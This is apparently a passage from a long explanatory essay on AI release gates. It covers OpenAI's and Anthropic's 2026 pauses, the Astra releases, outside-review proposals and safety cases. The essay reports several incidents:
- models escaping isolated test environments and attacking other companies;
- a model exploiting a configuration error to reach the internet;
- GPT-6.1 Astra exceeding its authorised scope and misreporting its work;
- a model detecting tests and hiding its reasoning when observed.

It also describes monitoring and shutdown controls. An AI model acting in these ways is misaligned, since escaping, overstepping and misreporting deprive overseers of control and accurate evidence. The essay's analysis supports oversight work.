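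OpenAI's employees also have the right to report suspected breaches and to ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. At NASA in 1986, McDonald had no comparable way to find out whether anyone had passed his objections on.

### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

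There is a reasonable case for this clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience honest users. OpenAI also announces the change publicly, so the waiver isn't hidden.

But a company can easily be more protective than one with almost no safeguards, and several small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one company's release creates a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each of the four could call its own contribution minor, although together they have doubled the risk to 4 percent.

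Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce a change only when it formally adjusts its requirements, so a competitor's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without any announcement.

### Rushed tests

Press reports in 2024 alleged that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o to meet a launch date, and reports in 2025 alleged that testers were getting less time than before. OpenAI denied cutting corners. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists GPT-4o among the models whose test results the company has published.

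A short test period does not prove that a gate is a formality. OpenAI was releasing better models more often, and it wrote in the 2025 framework that it needed automated tests that could keep up. It matters more whether OpenAI would have postponed the launch if the results had been bad, and nobody outside the company knows that about GPT-4o. The decisions of 2026 are better evidence, because OpenAI did stop something in several of them.

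### The pauses of July and August 2026

The first of these decisions concerned an unreleased model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let a limited number of employees use the model, then suspended access when it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI created new tests based on the failures, improved the model's behaviour, began monitoring whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

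This was a clear example of REVISE, because OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards before the model returned. But the model had passed the original tests, and OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests could predict everything a model might do.

In the same month, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither incident involved a publicly available version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compared such incidents to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. A gate applied only at release cannot protect people from harm a model causes before then.

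On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI staff had reached this conclusion the day before. OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release.

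OpenAI paused some work before anyone had shown that Astra was dangerous, but allowed work to continue in environments that met the new requirements. Thiokol's engineers had needed NASA to show similar caution about cold O-rings before the Challenger launch.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) linked further measures to Astra and the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs.

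The monitoring rules also put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

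Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Managers using Stage-Gate were rarely this firm. These pauses delayed research the company wanted to do, so they are fairly good evidence that its controls were more than a formality by August. They are much weaker evidence about the controls in July, which had failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face.

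### GPT-6 Astra: release with conditions

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that further tests had settled the question. Astra was the first model the company had designated as Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later and described much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

This was a conditional PASS. OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions and added safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user might have to review a flagged action. For companies that connected their own software to the model, the task would stop.

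These conditions are strong because, like the nurse in the hospital trial, they are in place from the first day. Their weakness is that OpenAI will face steady pressure to loosen them, because users have a reason to complain about every false alarm, while attacks the safeguards prevent may go unnoticed.

Earlier work on safeguards could explain why only two days passed between designation and release, a gap that looks suspiciously short. The framework has staff begin this work before the formal decision, and OpenAI had been tightening its controls on Astra for weeks.

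The hard block is more difficult to assess. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards. It could argue that it kept this commitment, because until 1 September it had only been unable to rule Critical out, and by then it had strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI had left the safeguards standard for Critical blank in its framework, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the result with, and it decided what would be enough while its own model was waiting for release.

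The rewritten framework might have supplied one. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version appears to have come out before Astra's release or in the ten weeks after it. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework in its 2025 terms, as a combination of automated tests and expert reviews. OpenAI therefore seems to have released its first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

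### GPT-6.1 Astra: STOP or REVISE?

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model in training used a configuration error on the 20th to gain limited internet access. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, and OpenAI rejected it for other reasons.

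Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld because it did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised and did not report its work accurately enough. The statement is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model would continue with a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had done, and was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects.

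Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at staying within scope. OpenAI treated staying within scope as something like a hard block. If it had averaged the two qualities in a scorecard, the improvement might have offset the decline.

The decision is hard to classify as either "stop" or "revise". OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. A base model is the product of the long first phase of training, before developers shape how it behaves. In November the company wrote that it had held Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

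This decision was a STOP for the version that failed and a REVISE for the base model. REVISE is the more useful description because OpenAI kept the base model and planned to change the training that followed, an option a drugmaker doesn't have when its molecule doesn't work.

OpenAI can choose new criteria if it treats the next version as a new system, but a resubmission must pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. It should also face tests that its developers haven't seen. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI should also count the attempts, because each new training run from the same base model is another chance to pass by luck.

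If OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against GPT-6 Astra's score, it also needs a fixed minimum, so that small declines don't add up over several releases. Barez noted that the company had not publicly explained what staying within scope and authorisation meant, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had used the older model's score or a fixed minimum.

### How much the refusal proves

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Barez wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield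 called the decision a small step and argued that the point was clear regulation led by governments, not slower development.

OpenAI announced the refusal the day before its annual developers' conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company that treated its review as a formality would have picked a less awkward moment. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and promised others soon. Its customers had plenty to use in the meantime, just as Starliner's astronauts had another spacecraft to bring them home.

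Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This makes the decision weaker evidence of a strong safety gate. Customers don't want a model that ignores their limits and lies about its work, so an ordinary product manager might have rejected it too. OpenAI's gatekeeper will face a harder test when a model is popular with users but fails a safety criterion in a way they don't notice.

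It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework produced the verdict. Its three tracked capabilities don't include honesty or staying within scope. Both appear in an appendix of possible safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' wishes, where lying to a user counts as evidence that the model doesn't follow instructions reliably. OpenAI describes that appendix as illustrative, so a model could fail on both honesty and scope without automatically failing the review.

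There is still a good safety reason to treat misreporting as seriously as OpenAI did. People who supervise an agent depend partly on its account of what it has done. If that account is false, they lose evidence they need for later decisions. NASA's managers lost such evidence when the readiness file left out the O-rings.

### A review before each stage

On 18 November OpenAI set out a wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The system divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

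| Stage | What happens there | Protections that OpenAI relies on most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Staff train and test the model in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, with wider access to the internet and company systems | The model's own good behaviour, controls on what it can do, and monitoring |
| External deployment | OpenAI makes it available to people and organisations more broadly | The same, with less reliance on isolation |

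The gate before internal use is the most valuable part of this design. The 2025 framework already covered powerful agents that only OpenAI's employees would use, but it required safeguards against a misbehaving model only if internal use was large-scale and the model had reached High in cybersecurity. The events of July showed that a model could do harm well before it reached the public or most of the staff.

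The long-running model had passed an evaluation before employees used it, so a new gate won't help much if it relies on old tests. OpenAI therefore requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it has begun to use safety cases, though it is still developing the practice. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environments, to test whether those environments can contain them. Frontier models now train without live internet access.

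OpenAI has also made it easier to reverse PASS. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that controls all the company's research jobs. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from the Control Room. If someone has stopped the job, the Control Room denies the request, and the model stops producing answers within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

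If the Control Room breaks down, the software blocks every request until the Control Room works again. This rule already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. It is the right default, but the system can stop a model only after a person or monitoring model detects a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that this is harder for a monitor when a model doesn't write out its intention to cheat.

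The November rules are vaguest about who must approve each decision. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so a model could move from research to thousands of employees' computers without either body looking at it. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the group's written recommendation before every move between stages and the committee's consent before the release of any Critical model.

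## Anthropic's pause commitment and proposals for outside reviewers

OpenAI writes its own release rules, and its chief executive can overrule the advisers who apply them. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, made a firmer commitment in 2023, when it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened the promise in February 2026 but still paused some of its work later that year. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a law that would block dangerous models.

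### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and listed the safeguards required at each one. The idea for such a policy came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how these policies work.

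In version 2.2, for example, a model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. A model that crossed a threshold needed better protection against theft and against users seeking help with weapons. If Anthropic didn't have those safeguards ready, it had to pause.

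Anthropic's pause commitment was a hard block, since no commercial benefit could make up for a missing safeguard. A pause was closer to REVISE than to STOP, because work could resume once the safeguards were in place. But Anthropic set the thresholds and judged the safeguards itself, and it could rewrite the policy at any time.

Other companies made similar promises. By December 2025, eight of the twelve policies that AI companies had published included conditions for halting development, according to METR. Anthropic's example probably helped, though sixteen companies had also agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such policies.

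### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes roadmaps of its planned safety work and reports on the risks of its models. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. TBPN Digest (2026) interpreted this as allowing Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones.

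A spokeswoman told Time, as quoted in TBPN Digest, that the policy environment had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety discussions had made little progress in Washington. She denied any connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

A serious argument supports this explanation. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. If only the most careful company pauses, less careful ones take the lead. A promise to pause alone made more sense when governments seemed likely to impose the same rule on everyone.

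Critics thought Anthropic had compromised its principles for commercial reasons. TBPN Digest objected that Anthropic had emphasised safety when it was far from the frontier but loosened its constraints once it competed directly with OpenAI and Google. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) described the change as a step away from one of the company's key commitments.

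The new condition is also badly suited to a close race, because the policy no longer requires a pause when a rival is just behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

The risk reports are useful to outsiders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi writes that such reports from Anthropic and other developers often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. He also thinks a company could easily game them. Anthropic already has one framework that it wrote to comply with California law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Even an honest report only provides evidence, and someone still has to decide what to do when that evidence is bad.

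### The pauses Anthropic made anyway

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

In late July Anthropic disclosed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a narrower response, in which the company halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier environments where it trains models by rewarding good results.

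Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This requirement gave staff who wanted to build new features a reason to finish the security work.

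On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

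Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see when pretraining began. The author still believed the company had moved something, because its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The delay also did no obvious harm to its share price, which rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the rise is little evidence of how investors saw the delay because index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day.

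### Did discretion work better than the rule?

Anthropic appears to have announced more pauses in the nine months after it weakened the rule than in the nearly two and a half years before. This is weak evidence for discretion over a stricter rule, because the models of 2026 were far more capable and the old rule might have required a pause by then too. A rule can also work without causing a pause, if it prompts the company to finish its safeguards early.

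Discretion had one advantage in the summer, because the incidents exposed faults in how Anthropic and its partners tested models, and a threshold based on what a model can do would probably have missed them. But those pauses came after models had already acted without permission, while the 2023 rule was meant to take effect before anything went wrong.

The old rule required a pause in one situation but also allowed Anthropic to pause in any other. The company could therefore have kept the rule and still made every one of its 2026 pauses, so those pauses are a poor argument for having weakened it.

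### Asking for the old rule as a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposes something close to the promise his company had dropped. He wants the law to stop developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", WPXI reports. A government agency would set the thresholds, and every developer near the frontier would have to comply with them. Such a law would remove Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its promise, because rivals could no longer overtake a company that paused.

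Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in June for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a draft bill Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October was much narrower. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, although Amodei wrote in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

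The main proposals for reviewing models from outside differ greatly in what they would let anyone refuse.

| Proposal | Who could refuse | On what evidence | With what force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody outside the company | What they see of its training, records and staff | Public criticism |
| Industry standards body | The body, if its members let it | Tests before public release | The members' agreement |
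| California's recommendations | State officials | Unredacted findings from licensed verifiers | Legal orders, including immediate shutdown |
| Minimum testing period | Nobody; every new model has to wait | None needed | Anthropic's own promise, or a law if Congress passes one |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Undecided | A measure of how well the model predicts text, other tests, and proof of safeguards | Undecided |

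### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, and OpenAI followed.

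With such access, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. Nobody could have worked this out from published test scores. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Zvi likewise writes that developers are letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

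Better access wouldn't let the evaluators stop anything. According to Rodriguez, when outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway, treating an inconclusive result as a PASS, as had happened with Challenger's O-rings.

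Evaluators also need the company to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to CalMatters (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before their public release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hoped to launch it by early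 2027, without government oversight.

Voluntary membership undermines the comparison with FINRA. FINRA is a private body, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal regulator supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI company that didn't like a voluntary body's verdict could leave and release its model.

Pre-release tests under common standards would still be useful, because a company that ignored a bad result would have to do so openly, in view of its rivals. But the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) notes that the accord provides for outside assessments but creates no public authority that can demand access or punish a company for failing.

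### California's recommendations

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for emergencies. The next year he signed a weaker law that requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, he ordered state agencies to reconsider some of the ideas he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

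In November, the agencies recommended that the state set minimum standards and license independent organisations to turn them into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these organisations would assess models continually and give regulators unredacted findings, which METR could not give its readers.

California might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, and it could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. Both measures are good responses to the pressure that Saurous described. An adviser like QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, would also risk losing its licence.

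Officials could order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger passed, and then investigate what happened. Separately, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

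Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that words like "emergency" call for judgement and that no one has said what evidence would be enough, so officials would have to work that out under pressure. It is reasonable to require compelling evidence of imminent danger before shutting down a model that millions of people already use. Applied before a release, the same requirement would wrongly place the burden of proof on those who want to stop it, as happened with Challenger. A law based on these recommendations should therefore also say whether a company may release a model that has failed a state test but poses no immediate threat.

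None of this was law at the end of November. State legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers. Three members of Congress had also outlined a federal bill with emergency powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes the White House shutting down Anthropic's flagship models in 2026, so the federal government has already intervened at least once. Other developers can't learn from a single such intervention what evidence they would need to proceed.

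### A compulsory wait

Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, so that people have time to test a model before developers use it to help build the next one.

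If a company trains a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of that time, and the company could easily plan around it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover between half and three quarters of it.

A fixed wait needs no expert to judge whether a model is safe, and it protects testers from a manager in a hurry. But it isn't a gate, because it ends on the same day whether the tests go well or badly. Under a 90-day wait, a model that tried to escape on day 10 could be designing its successor on day 91. To make the wait a gate, Congress would have to require the developer to pass certain tests before it can end.

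Someone would also have to check that the company had waited. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei assigned nobody to check the 14 days and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check the wait and decide what counts as safety work if the company logged every use of the new model and let them see the log.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

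OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

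A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and perplexity often isn't. Models read text in pieces that can be shorter than a word, and each company divides text differently. If two models give the same probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 80, a perplexity of 4 for the first corresponds to 4^(100/80), or about 5.7, for the second. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit, such as the character.

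Other problems are harder to fix. Infocom, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its model much better at planning a cyberattack. OpenAI has published its progress on the measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

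OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Sam Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had been more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested limiting how fast AI capability could grow each year and creating an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict how developers used their models.

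### Objections to an outside gatekeeper

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Hassabis expected a testing body to need substantial funds, mostly from the industry, to hire good staff and pay for computing. The FDA employs its own expert reviewers, but it had decades to recruit them. Until a new regulator has enough staff, it can make the developer prove its case, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do, and refuse approval when the argument has an obvious gap.

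A regulator that relies on industry money and staff is more likely to end up serving the companies it regulates. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests and waiting periods that might ruin a challenger. Amodei's law would apply only at or near the frontier, which would protect small developers until they become competitive. A public body with its own budget would be much less open to this objection than the one the companies are planning.

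A delay would also postpone the benefits of better models, which could speed up medical research or find security flaws before attackers do. But Rodriguez notes that customers would keep the models they already have, and people have barely begun to use those models' capabilities.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a wait with every new model could eventually use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of American models. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has time for reasonable precautions.

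The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the other side sprints to catch up. To escape this scenario, the side that is behind has to become more worried about a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't achieve that. On this view, sharing evidence of AI accidents with China might do more good than export controls, although a model with two players and four parameters leaves out a great deal.

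The article also questions whether the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to a limit. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at an American company, but an agreement with China would need inspectors with similar access there. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

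## Safety cases for frontier AI

An official who can refuse a model needs a basis for that decision. The developer could provide a table of test results with cut-offs agreed in advance, or it could write a safety case, which researchers have proposed for frontier AI since 2024 and OpenAI began using in 2026. Applying both methods to one hypothetical release shows how they differ.

### A verdict from a table

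Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model that writes and repairs software. It mainly worries that criminals will use the model to break into other firms' networks. Its staff build 50 practice networks similar to those of small firms, switch off the model's refusals, and have it attack each network once. They also send the finished product 1,000 requests for help with attacks and give it 500 ordinary tasks with clear limits on what it may access or change. The company sets the cut-offs for the results before the tests begin.

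| Test | PASS | REVISE | STOP | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice networks the model broke into, out of 50 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 10 | 11 or more | 2 |
| Harmful requests it helped with, out of 1,000 | 0 to 10 | 11 to 100 | 101 or more | 6 |
| Tasks in which it exceeded its permission, out of 500 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 25 | 26 or more | 1 |

The model's overall verdict is the worst verdict in any row, so it gets a PASS. Anyone with the results can check this in a minute. The table also makes models easy to compare. If the previous model had scored 0, 34 and 2, its verdict would have been REVISE, and its developers would have known to work on harmful requests.

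But a reader can't tell from the table why two networks are acceptable and three are not, or what breaking into a practice network implies about a real one.

### The same release as a safety case

The company begins its safety case with the claim that, during six months of sale, a determined criminal who uses the model will have at most a 10 percent chance of breaking into a typical small firm's network. It then supports this with three smaller claims.

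| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can rarely break into such a network | It succeeded on 2 of 50, or 4 percent | Criminals get no more out of the model than the testers did |
| It refuses to help most criminals anyway | It helped with 6 of 1,000 harmful requests | Criminals word their requests much as the testers did |
| Staff shut out the criminals it does help | A monitor caught 9 of 10 staged attacks | Someone who loses an account can't easily open another |

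The first assumption is doubtful. The testers let the model attack each network once, while a criminal could let it try 20 times. If the model has a 4 percent chance on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56 percent. But if two of the 50 practice networks were badly protected and the other 48 were beyond the model's ability, more attempts would not help, and the model would still breach only 4 percent of the networks.

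The test results fit both explanations because nobody attacked any network twice, so the evidence for this claim is inconclusive. The remedy is to run the unchanged model 20 times on each network. The company could instead limit each customer to two attempts, which would keep the chance below 8 percent even in the worse scenario. Its argument would then depend heavily on the last assumption in the table, since a criminal with ten accounts could still make 20 attempts.

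Both methods used the same test of the 50 networks. The table only required staff to compare the result, 2, with a cut-off. The gap appeared when the safety case required them to explain what that result meant for a real firm.

### Using the case as evidence and the gate as the decision

A safety case takes much longer to read than a table, two companies' cases are hard to compare, and a good writer can make a weak argument persuasive. It also doesn't specify what happens when a reviewer is only partly convinced, so developers could answer each objection with another paragraph until the reviewer gave in.

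The company can avoid most of these problems by using both a safety case and a gate, which would give the gatekeeper a quick verdict and a written reason to trust it. The safety case explains why the cut-offs are strict enough, and the gate has a fixed rule for turning the results into a verdict. In the example, the first row of the table would count the networks that the model broke into within 20 attempts. The company would also add a rule that the model can't get a PASS while the safety case contains an untested assumption that could make the top claim false.

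### The proposals of 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes much the same division of labour. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's leaders make the "go/no go" decision. As in British nuclear regulation, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

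"Safety cases for frontier AI" divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example is an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a set of capability limits. The scope includes an allowance for improvements that users and developers make after release. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the company must write a new case.

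Nobody could confirm that objective by watching the model, because it would have to run for about 30 million years without such an event to show it with 95 percent confidence. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be sufficient, and they expect early safety cases to use capability limits as a substitute for measuring risk directly. Those cases would therefore depend heavily on experts' judgment about which capabilities matter and where to set the limits.

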